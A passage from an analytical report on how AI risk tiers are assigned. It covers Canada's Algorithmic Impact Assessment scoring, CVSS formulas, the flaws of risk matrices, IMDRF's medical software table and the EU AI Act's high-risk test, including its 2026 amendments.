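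The later project scored more points but was assigned a lower level. The newer questionnaire had a higher maximum score, so the same number of points was a smaller percentage of it. Since 27 points counted as Level II in version 0.9.1, that version's maximum must have been below 108.

Employment and Social Development Canada's answers also changed between its two *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. In the earlier assessment, the department reported that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added 3 points. In the later one, it answered "No" to the same question, for 0 points. A "Yes" would have brought the later total to 33, or 26%, and put the project in Level II, with an expert review and a public notice. The department also described the earlier system as replacing a human decision and the later one as supporting an officer.

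None of this is evidence of intent to lower the score. The analyst may have had good reasons for each answer, and the later project also received 4 points for connecting to other IT systems, which an applicant seeking a low score might have avoided. But the same assessment has a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other, which is hard to reconcile with the answer about IT systems. The case shows how much can depend on a yes-or-no answer about public scrutiny, on which two honest officials could easily differ.

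Readers outside government have little to check such answers against. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of IRCC's visa system and the public reaction to it, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long explanation. Departments fill in the form themselves, and Kaye reports that they do not have to work with the Treasury Board team that maintains it, although an official on the team thinks assessments are more robust when they do. In the early years, IT departments often completed the form without lawyers or specialists in social impacts. The Secretariat also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department that has investigated less can end up with a lower tier, which is the opposite of the labs' precautionary classification.

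Departments can easily experiment with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such forms, noted that it was the only one to score answers in real time. According to its front page, departments can use it as often as they need. The answers stay on the user's computer until the department publishes a result. This helps a team find out early which duties it faces, but it also lets the team see which answer would change the level.

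### What one point buys

Both the points and the software are public. According to the Government of Canada's notes on the code, each answer's label ends in its weight, so an answer labelled "item1-3" is worth 3. Treasury Board officials told Kaye's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, that they set a question's points by judging its significance relative to the other questions. This method is reasonable and probably the only one available.

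IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) for the work permit system show some of these judgements. IRCC received 4 points for answering that the stakes of the decisions were very high. It received another 4 because the system connects to other IT systems, 4 because it draws on several data sources, and 4 because a different part of the organisation had developed it. Removing the IT connection would therefore lower the score by the same amount as if the decisions were no longer high-stakes.

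Scoring graded answers also means assuming distances between the grades. An impact on people's rights scores 1 point if it is "little to no impact" and 2 if it is moderate. Effects that last months score 1 point more than brief ones. The form therefore counts these two steps as equally serious, and an IT connection as four times as serious as either, though nobody has measured these distances. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because they have only one step, but their points must still be set relative to those of every other question.

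The rates also change when officials revise the form. The project area's share of all available points fell from 21% in the older version to 13% now, while the system area's rose from zero to 10%. Adding a question raises the maximum score, which lowers the percentage score of every system that gets no points on that question. A system could therefore move down a level after such a revision even though its risks stayed the same.

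How far can low grades elsewhere hide a severe impact? The later benefits project offers a test. It earned 9 of its 30 points in the impact area, where the maximum was 42. Suppose that it had instead received the worst possible answer to every impact question, with no other answer changed:

21 + 42 = 63 points, or exactly 50% of 126

The project would be in Level II, and the software could decide alone. This test is slightly unfair, because a team with such a system should also answer "Yes" to the question about very high stakes. That would raise the total to 67 points, or 53%, and put the system in Level III. But enough mitigation points would lower the score to about 57, or 45%, and return the system to Level II despite the worst possible impact.

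The current version has the same structure. Impact accounts for at most 31% of all points, so even a system with the maximum impact score needs another 33 points from other areas to reach Level III. A system with no points for data can never reach Level IV, because the other areas add up to 67%. Yet the directive describes Level IV by consequences alone, as decisions with very high impacts that are often irreversible and perpetual. If the description and the score give different levels, the score applies, because departments must carry out the duties that the assessment determines.

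Data problems and poor explanations make errors more likely, so a system with a severe impact and sound engineering may be less dangerous than its impact alone suggests. This supports combining the factors when risk is calculated by multiplying likelihood by severity. It is a weaker defence of adding them, because the points for a data source then count just as much when the decision is trivial as when it is life-changing.

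An additive score captures how many small factors accumulate. The work permit system scored no more than 4 points on any question, and IRCC rated its impact on rights, dignity, health, finances and the environment as "little to no" in all five areas, reasoning that the tools can only approve eligibility and never refuse anyone. A rule based only on those five ratings would put the system in the lowest tier. The additive score puts it well inside Level II because many ordinary features, such as personal data, discretion and several data sources, each add points.

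### Security scores

Software security uses a more elaborate version of the same arithmetic. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams, rates software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has been developing a score for AI agents that starts from CVSS and accounts for features such as autonomy and tool use. Any weakness in the CVSS score carries over to a score built on it.

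Version 3.1 of CVSS, for a flaw whose effects stay within the affected component, adds two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality (the secrecy of data), integrity (its correctness) and availability (access to it). Each takes the value 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. The other four values describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw, based on where the attacker can act from, how difficult the attack is, what prior access it needs and whether a user has to help. The score is the sum of the two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place.

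Suppose an attacker can easily exploit a flaw in an AI agent over the internet without having an account or tricking anyone. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. If the flaw exposes all of the agent's data and does nothing else, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60, and the score is 7.5. If it causes only a low loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) ≈ 3.37, and the score is 7.3. Small losses therefore also add up in CVSS, where three low losses score almost as high as one high loss.

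That ranking depends on the numbers assigned to the labels. If "low" were worth 0.30 instead of 0.22, the flaw with three low losses would score 8.2 and rank above the one that exposes everything. The decimals make the scores look more precise than the labels justify. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with a table based partly on experts' rankings of groups of flaws, which makes the judgement involved easier to see but does not remove it.

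### Overrides for extreme grades

The usual repair for an additive score is an *override clause*, a rule that puts a system in at least a certain tier if one factor is extreme, whatever the total. In symbols:

final tier = the higher of (tier from the sum, tier from the override)

Canada could, for instance, place every system with a very high and irreversible impact in Level III or above. The benefits project with the worst possible impact would then need a person to make its decisions, however many audit logs it kept. This override has to come after the mitigation deduction, because otherwise the deduction could undo it.

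An override reintroduces the maximum rule for the factors it covers, so a single mistaken grade on one of them can change the tier. It can raise a system's tier but never lower it, which enlarges the upper tiers. In the earlier example, if any grade of 5 overrides the plain sum, all four systems are in the top tier.

The choice of which question triggers an override matters as much as the principle of having one. IRCC answered that the stakes of its work permit decisions were very high, but that the system had little to no impact on anyone's rights, health or finances. Both answers are defensible, since the decisions matter a great deal to applicants but the tools cannot refuse anybody. An override tied to the stakes question would move the system to Level III, while one tied to the impact questions would leave it in Level II. The difference would be modest for IRCC, because its officers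 already make the final decisions. For a department that wanted full automation, the answer to the stakes question would be worth a whole level instead of 4 points.

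## Risk matrices and their errors

An override corrects a sum when one grade is extreme. A risk matrix replaces the sum with a table in which the designer assigns a tier to every pair of grades. A designer who thinks a possible catastrophe should never be in the lowest tier, however unlikely, can put a higher tier in the cells for unlikely catastrophes.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, reproduces a typical table of likelihood against severity from MIL-STD-882C, a US military safety standard:

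| Likelihood | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High | High |
| Probable | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Remote | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Improbable | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

A team describes a hazard, picks the row and column that fit best, and reads off the tier. For instance, a critical accident with a remote likelihood is a medium risk.

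This is quick, but it can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one pipe leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. The first loses 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much as the second. Both leaks arguably count as frequent, but the first is rated a medium risk because an ounce of fuel is negligible, and the second a high risk because 10 pounds is at least marginal. A team could avoid the error by treating a week of small leaks as one event, but the standard's table does not specify what counts as an event.

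### Cox's three conditions

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined when a matrix can agree with the quantities behind it. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and that risk is their product, the expected harm. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that goes through the proofs, sets out Cox's three conditions:

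- *Weak consistency*: every hazard in the top tier has a higher expected harm than every hazard in the bottom tier.
- *Between-ness*: if likelihood and severity rise together, a hazard cannot jump from the bottom tier to the top one without passing through a tier in between.
- *Consistent colouring*: hazards with equal expected harm are in the same tier. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal harm are curves and cell edges are straight, so Cox requires it only for the top and bottom tiers.

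These conditions leave a designer very little freedom, even though they sound undemanding. Weak consistency alone means that a top-tier cell can never share an edge with a bottom-tier cell. If they did share one, the curve of equal expected harm through the edge's midpoint would slope downwards and cut through both cells. Some hazards in the bottom-tier cell would then have a higher expected harm than some in the top-tier cell, which weak consistency rules out. A top-tier cell also cannot be in the lowest row or column, because those cells contain hazards with an expected harm close to zero.

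With all three conditions, every cell in the lowest row and column must be in the bottom tier, and no cell in the second-lowest row or column can be in the top tier. For a 4-by-4 matrix with three tiers, only one arrangement remains. With equal steps on both axes, it looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1 | Low | Medium | High | High |
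| 0.5–0.75 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 0.25–0.5 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 0–0.25 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The military matrix breaks Cox's conditions. It puts an improbable catastrophe in the medium tier and a remote one in the high tier, but the conditions would require low for the first and at most medium for the second. Whether that is a fault depends on whether expected harm is the right measure. Many people would rather prevent one disaster that kills a thousand people than a thousand accidents that kill one each. A designer who shares that preference has good reason to break Cox's conditions, unless the severity scale already reflects it.

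### How a matrix can do worse than chance

Even a matrix that meets the conditions can rank two hazards wrongly. The simplest example is a 2-by-2 matrix with both axes cut at 0.5. Hazards above 0.5 on both axes are in the top tier, hazards below 0.5 on both are in the bottom tier, and hazards in the other two cells are in the middle tier.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Severity | Expected harm | Tier |
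|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.485 | Middle |
| Y | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.260 | Top |

X is nearly twice as harmful as Y but is in the lower tier. Adding cells does not necessarily fix this, since Y is still high and X still medium in the 4-by-4 matrix above, the only one that Cox's conditions allow. The conditions guarantee only that risks in the top tier are greater than risks in the bottom one.

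That comparison applies to few pairs of hazards. If hazards are spread evenly over the 2-by-2 matrix, a quarter of them are in the top cell and a quarter in the bottom cell, so the chance that a random pair has one in each is 2 × ¼ × ¼ = 12.5%. For every other pair, the matrix either gives both hazards the same tier or may rank them in the wrong order. Cox says that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of pairs.

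A matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a coin toss when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that worse harms tend to be rarer. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is below 0.5 on both axes, so it is in the bottom tier, with an expected harm of 0.14. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.60 and a severity of 0.15 is in the middle tier, although its expected harm is only 0.09. Expected harm is s × (0.75 − s), where s is the severity, and this is above 0.125 for every hazard in the bottom tier and below 0.125 for every hazard in the middle tier. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of hazards from different tiers in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank half of them correctly on average.

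Such correlations are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that safety work makes hazards with serious consequences rarer. AI labs likewise apply their strongest safeguards to the most dangerous abilities.

### What happened with real hazards and real readers

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They took the frequencies mostly from Canadian donor data for 1987 to 1996 and graded severity themselves. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of negative correlation under which a matrix can fail. Yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly across tiers. It misranked hazards only after the researchers added four artificial ones to fill a gap in the data. It rated two of these, with risk values of 0.21 and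 0.50, as medium, but rated a real virus with an observed value of 3 as low.

The same study found *range compression*, meaning that one tier contains very different risks. The low tier ran from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. The oil industry has a more extreme case. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel's review of 30 industry papers that recommend matrices. If the top severity grade starts at $20 million, a $20 million loss counts the same as a $50 billion one, roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout. The review found that most of the papers coloured their cells inconsistently and that small changes to the boundaries between grades could reorder the risks.

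Disagreement between raters is another source of error. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning about "significant variation between raters" from the international standard on risk assessment techniques. On the scale used for the blood infections, each severity grade is ten times the one below, so two doctors who differ by one severity grade on hepatitis C differ tenfold in their estimates of its risk.

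People also misread finished matrices. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments in which 2,699 people in the UK answered 18 questions comparing flood risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more. In the first experiment, people with a standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and people with a short text got 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second, everyone was told that each grade stood for a fivefold increase. People whose axes were labelled 1 to 5 got 7.6 right on average, while those whose axes were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 got 10.4. People apparently treat the steps between ordinary grade numbers as equal even after reading that they are not. Most participants had little experience of matrices, so the result may not hold for professionals.

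### The defence of matrices

Practitioners mostly defend matrices as an aid to conversation. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, considers them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. When nobody has data, filling in a grid at least makes an engineer and a lawyer state their assumptions about the same hazard. Talbot also objects that Cox's criticisms concern badly designed matrices and that 2-by-2 matrices are rarely, if ever, used in practice. The second point is fair, but the 4-by-4 version also puts X and Y in the wrong order. Vatanpour and colleagues take a middle position, saying that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

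That advice is hard to follow when the matrix determines legal duties. People in a workshop can ignore the colours if they notice that X looks worse than Y, but a regulator whose rule refers to the colour has to give Y the stricter duties unless the rule allows exceptions.

### The table for medical software

Several matrices for AI avoid the problem of estimating likelihood by using other axes. The best known comes from IMDRF, a forum of medical-device regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software with a medical purpose that is not part of a hardware device, whether or not it contains AI. One axis is the state of the patient's condition. The other is the significance of the information, or how directly the software's output leads to action:

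| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* explains that Category IV has the highest impact on patients or public health. IMDRF presents the table as a common vocabulary, not a regulatory classification.

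The table is equivalent to an additive score in which each axis contributes 1 to 3 points, with 3 for "critical" and for "treats or diagnoses". A total of 6 is Category IV, 5 is III, 4 is II, and anything lower is I. A high score on one axis can therefore offset a low score on the other. Software that treats a minor complaint is in Category II, as is software that informs doctors about a life-threatening one.

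IMDRF builds in one correction. If untrained people use the software for a serious condition without a specialist's support, the condition counts as critical. The category rises because such users are less likely to notice a mistake.

Both grades come from the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for. System A, the imaginary program that suggests drug doses for a rare disease, is in Category III if the manufacturer describes it as supporting the safe use of a medicine, because it then "drives" treatment. The same program, used for the same patients, could be in Category II if the manufacturer describes it as informing doctors of treatment options, with no immediate action to follow. An inspector can at least compare the description with what doctors do, which is easier than checking a predicted error rate.

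IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the table without replacing it. It discusses the degree of autonomy, how fast a product can spread, and changes through updates. These are considerations for describing a device and its risks, and IMDRF says not to use them as a checklist. Two programs that differ greatly in autonomy or reach can still fall in the same cell of the table.

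### Rights that do not add up

The EU AI Act requires some organisations, mainly public bodies, to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed a method for this that uses several small matrices. One combines the probability of an adverse effect and the share of people exposed to it into a likelihood. Another combines the gravity of the effect and the effort needed to overcome it into a severity. A third combines likelihood and severity into a level of impact on one right. The assessor repeats this for each right.

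Mantelero opposes adding the results into a total. Each right protects something different, and good privacy protection does not make up for discrimination. Like a sum, an average would let low grades hide a severe one, and every unaffected right an assessor added to the list would lower the average further.

Separate results are harder to turn into a tier. If the worst-affected right determines the tier, as under the maximum rule, an applicant who suffers moderate harm to privacy, equal treatment and the right to a hearing is rated no higher than one who suffers only one of these harms. The standard on risk assessment provides no way to combine them, because according to it nobody can define how many low risks equal a medium one. Mantelero's approach works best when each affected right triggers its own remedy, as each domain does in most AI labs' frameworks.

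### China's three factors

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 also has no likelihood axis. It grades systems on scenario, intelligence (roughly, how capable the system is) and scale.

With a third factor, officials filling in a complete table would have 27 cells to fill at three grades per factor, and 125 at five. A formula is less work, but officials must again choose an aggregation rule. A highly capable system that controls a single chemical plant would be in the top level under a maximum rule, but multiplying the grades could put it well below a popular shopping assistant.

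Scale is easier to verify than likelihood, since a company can count its users and a regulator can ask for the records. But scale measures how many people a failure could reach, not how often the system fails.

### Tiers based on numbers

In a 2025 proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo and colleagues instead want to keep likelihood and, where possible, express it as a number. Each tier would correspond to a given chance of a given harm, as in nuclear safety and aviation. In their example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable.

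If one cut-off on expected harm produces all four verdicts, these figures imply that the serious harm is more than 17 times (0.85 ÷ 0.05) but less than 95 times (0.95 ÷ 0.01) as bad as the insignificant one. A thousand deaths are surely more than 95 times as bad as an insignificant harm, so either "serious" means something much milder here or the tiers do not follow expected harm. Numbers make this kind of problem easier to see than labels such as "marginal" do.

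Caputo and colleagues largely accept the objection that nobody can yet estimate likelihoods for many AI harms. They say that some estimates have "unacceptably large error bars", that the severity of losing control of an AI is hard to estimate, and that damage to fundamental rights seems inherently qualitative. For such risks they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions as lower ones. Where that is impossible, they would define them by capabilities. They think cyberattacks are the best place to start using numerical estimates, because organisations already report incidents and small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones.

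Another proposal is to use *safety buffers*, which move borderline systems into the higher tier. The buffer grows with the measurement error. Suppose a tier begins at 10 expected deaths a year and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. To keep dangerous systems out of the lower tier, a regulator would have to move up every system with a best estimate above 1. Many of those systems would belong in the lower tier, and their owners would have a reason to argue for a lower estimate or a smaller margin of error.

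Someone who cannot say whether a harm has a 0.1% or a 10% chance still has to choose a row in a risk matrix, and the finished matrix doesn't show that uncertainty. Krisper recommends asking for a plausible range and simulating the outcomes many times, which gives a spread of possible losses. For AI the spread would often be very wide, but a decision-maker could at least see how uncertain the estimate is.

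### Why likelihood is easier to shade

To *shade* a grade is to choose the most favourable value that one can still defend. Assessors can shade both severity and likelihood. Cox notes that nobody can grade severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. But an outsider can often check a severity grade by reasoning about what the system does. For example, a doctor can confirm that a wrong dose would kill. A claim that wrong doses are rare is harder to check, because it concerns events that mostly have not happened yet.

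Testing helps less than one might expect. Suppose a company says that its system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions, and an auditor tests 1,000 decisions without finding one. If the true rate were ten times higher, at one in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would still be

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

An auditor would need to see about 3,000 error-free decisions to reject an error rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and those decisions would have to resemble the ones the system will face in use. One accident after release would not disprove a company's claim that the rate is one in 10,000, because a system with that rate still makes errors.

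The owner can also choose whether to state likelihood per use or per year. One error in 100,000 uses sounds remote, but a system with a million uses a year would make ten errors a year.

Krisper gives the example of ISO 26262, a car safety standard that adds up grades for severity, exposure and controllability to set a safety level. Exposure, the factor closest to likelihood, measures how often drivers meet a hazardous situation. It is grade 2 if most drivers meet the situation a few times a year, and grade 3 if the average driver meets it once a month or more. It is unclear from these descriptions which grade applies to six times a year. An engineer may also measure exposure as a share of driving time, which can give a different grade from a count of occasions. For a hazard with the highest grades on all three factors, reducing the exposure grade by one lowers the safety level from D to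 C, which Krisper estimates halves the development effort.

This is an opportunity and a motive for shading, not an observed case. Talbot acknowledges that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings, but only as a general limitation of matrices. Shading would be hard to detect because an honest engineer could choose the lower exposure grade for the same stated reasons.

A small change to an estimate can move a hazard near a cut-off into a different tier. If X had a likelihood of 0.51, it would be in the top tier with an expected harm of 0.505. Lowering the likelihood estimate to 0.49 would reduce the expected harm by only 4% but move X to the middle tier. Nobody can measure the likelihood of a new AI system's failures to within two percentage points.

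A matrix designer can make shading harder by replacing likelihood with a factor that outsiders can test. For cybersecurity, IMDRF's draft of the 2025 document focused more on how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw than on the probability of harm, according to the medical-device consultancy NAMSA. A tester can try the attack and report whether it worked. But this doesn't measure how many attackers will try, which is the part of likelihood a company is least able to know.

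## The EU AI Act's tiers as categories with exceptions

The EU AI Act sets a system's tier through lists of product types and uses, with exceptions, rather than through a computed score. EU legislators considered the severity and likelihood of harm when they wrote the lists, so companies mostly don't have to weigh these factors again to find a system's tier.

The Act has four tiers for AI systems. It bans a few practices, such as reading employees' emotions at work. The most extensive duties apply to *high-risk* systems and include risk management, documentation and human oversight. Providers of some other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and almost no duties apply to the remaining systems. General-purpose models have their own classification, which includes the presumption based on 10²⁵ operations of training compute.

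A system that qualifies for an exception to a ban normally moves down one tier and remains covered by the Act. For example, employers may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a non-binding reading of the Act, classifies such a system as high-risk unless another exception applies.

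### The high-risk test in logical form

Article 6 of the Act has two routes into the high-risk tier:

high-risk = (P AND T) OR (U AND NOT E)

- P: the system is a *safety component* of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product. These laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods.
- T: those laws require a third party to assess the product.
- U: the *provider*, usually the developer, intends the system for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration.
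- E: the system is exempt under Article 6(3). This exemption is available only on the second route.

The grades given earlier to four imaginary systems have little bearing on their tiers under the Act. System A suggests drug doses, so it is medical-device software. EU law requires an outside body to assess nearly all software that informs treatment, which makes A high-risk by the first route. System B screens benefit claims and System D ranks emergency patients, and Annex III lists both uses. System C runs an industrial plant at night and had a 4 for both severity and autonomy, but its tier depends on the kind of plant. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and does not mention chemical plants. If C controls a chemical plant, it is high-risk only when it is, or is part of, a product that needs third-party assessment.

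The tier doesn't depend on how many people the system affects either, so a tool that ranks three applicants for a bakery job is in the same tier as one that ranks three million applicants.

Even with categories, though, a small difference in how a system is used can change its tier. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law obliges it to. The firm acts on its own behalf, so its system is not a high-risk law-enforcement tool. If the police delegated the same analysis to the firm, using the same software on the same suspects, the system could be high-risk.

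### Four exemptions and a veto

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. The final text added Article 6(3), which can exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity, for instance by making a finished text clearer.
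- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading.
- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing files.

Profiling defeats all four. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data protection law: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. The exemption is therefore

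E = (a OR b OR c OR d) AND NOT profiling

Profiling therefore overrides the exceptions to high-risk status, but only for uses listed in Annex III. A shop's recommendation engine profiles customers but is not high-risk, because Annex III does not list shopping.

The definition of profiling leaves room for argument. The European Commission says that sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling always involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Whether sorting involves any of these depends on its purpose.

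The four conditions come under a broader sentence in Article 6(3), which exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A company whose harmless tool meets none of the conditions might hope to rely on that sentence alone. A strict regulator might want the tool both to meet a condition and to pass a separate risk test.

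The European Commission rejects both readings. In its draft, it treats the list of conditions as exhaustive, with no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, also takes this to mean that there is no general exemption for harmless systems. Under the same reading, a system that meets one condition may be exempt even if some risk remains.

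Influence on the decision still matters, because the Commission wants the four conditions interpreted with it in mind. That makes it the closest thing to a graded factor in the exemption, though there is no scale for measuring it.

### Three recruitment tools

Annex III lists AI for recruiting or selecting people, including AI used to target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates.

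| Tool | Listed use | Condition met | Profiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants | Yes | None | Yes | High-risk |
| Reformats CVs | Probably | (a) or (d) | No | Exempt |
| Checks past hiring decisions for anomalies | Yes | (c) | Not if the data are anonymous | Exempt |

The ranking tool fails every step of the test for an exception. Ranking candidates is a value judgement, so it is neither procedural nor preparatory, and it evaluates how well people would do a job, which is profiling. The tool does not become exempt because recruiters are free to ignore the ranking. In one of the draft's examples, recruiters can override a list of the "top 5 candidates", but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

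The CV tool is exempt as long as it only changes the format. It would lose the exemption if it also produced a suitability score or marked some experience as less useful. The draft is slightly inconsistent about which condition applies. It describes a similar tool, which organises CVs in a searchable database, as performing a narrow procedural task, but cites the clause on preparatory tasks.

The provider of an exempt system has to document its reasoning and register the system, while the provider of a system outside Annex III doesn't have to do either. The European Commission says that software that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use. The maker of a CV formatter therefore has a reason to argue that its product doesn't "analyse" applications.

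Whether the anomaly checker is high-risk depends on when it runs and what data it uses. If it audits completed hiring rounds with anonymous records, it meets condition (c). That condition permits more than the others, because a flagged discrepancy may lead a person to revise the original decision after a meaningful review. But if the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions, it is high-risk, because the profiling veto covers anyone the system evaluates, not only applicants.

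Small design changes can determine whether a tool is high-risk. Software that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter chose is exempt in the draft. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because those qualifications help determine who gets the job.

### How a new use joins the list

The Commission weighs the usual risk factors when it considers adding a use to Annex III. Article 7 of the Act lists eleven, including how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Others are whether people can opt out, how much power the operator has over them, how easy the outcome is to reverse, and how large the benefits are.

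Article 7 sets no scale, weight or cut-off for any of these factors. The Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already on the list. This requires comparing overall risk, but the article doesn't specify how to combine the factors into an overall risk. It is also unclear whether the benchmark is the least risky use on the list or a typical one, which could decide many borderline cases.

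Because benefits are among the factors, a system's usefulness can offset a serious risk, but no one has set how much benefit offsets how much risk. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, openly assigns a fixed number of points to each answer. The EU approach has the advantage that companies can't adjust their answers to lower a score by a point. Instead, they have reason to try to influence the list, where an industry can lobby over a whole category at once.

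The Commission may also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses significant risks and if removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. It may change the four exemption conditions too, and it must review the list every year.

### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act from 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect is delay, but it also changed the high-risk test.

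Legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" in the first route because they thought the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk. A component now has a *safety function* only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and under recital 7 the provider determines that purpose. Functions such as convenience, efficiency and user assistance do not count.

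This sounds like an invitation to relabel safety features as comfort features. The definition has a second half, however, and that half does not depend on what the provider declares:

safety component = (its purpose is to reduce safety risks) OR (its failure endangers people or property)

The European Commission describes providers as having a high degree of control over whether their software has a safety function, and less over whether a fault in it would be dangerous. For example, software that makes a gas boiler burn more efficiently has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that just schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would only leave the house cold or the bill high.

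The Act may leave a small gap for damage to property. Under a new paragraph, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency and the like are not safety components. The next paragraph makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger "health and safety", but unlike the definition, it does not mention property. A provider whose efficiency software could flood an empty warehouse might try to use this omission to argue that the software is not a safety component.

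A requirement for third-party assessment also no longer counts toward a product's classification if it exists solely because of risks that do not affect health and safety, such as radio interference. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows official standards assess its own product, but according to the European Commission, choosing this easier procedure still does not lower the tier.

An AI safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under the Act, even though most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

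The main dispute over exempt systems was whether providers should still have to register them in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty. Legislators kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form. Providers still have to name the exemption condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their grounds for relying on it or list the countries where they sell the system. A journalist or a rejected applicant can therefore learn that a company claims its system performs a "preparatory task", but not the company's reasons. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

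The same Regulation also shows that a category need not depend on declared purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if the provider intends this use, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A system that meets the second test is banned even if its provider calls it a general photo editor.

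### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use is listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product laws in Annex I. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had published only one by then.

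The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so any claim about gaming the high-risk test is a prediction. One of the more plausible predictions is that companies will time releases to avoid the duties. A system on the market before the high-risk rules take effect for its category stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and a single unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. This gives a company a reason to release a hiring tool in November 2027 and then describe each update as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

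The transition rule has an ordinary justification, since it would be harsh to make every company recertify products it sold lawfully. But the rule treats identical systems differently depending on when they were released, and it helps tools that need frequent improvement much less than tools that can stay unchanged.

### The draft guidelines' rules against circumvention

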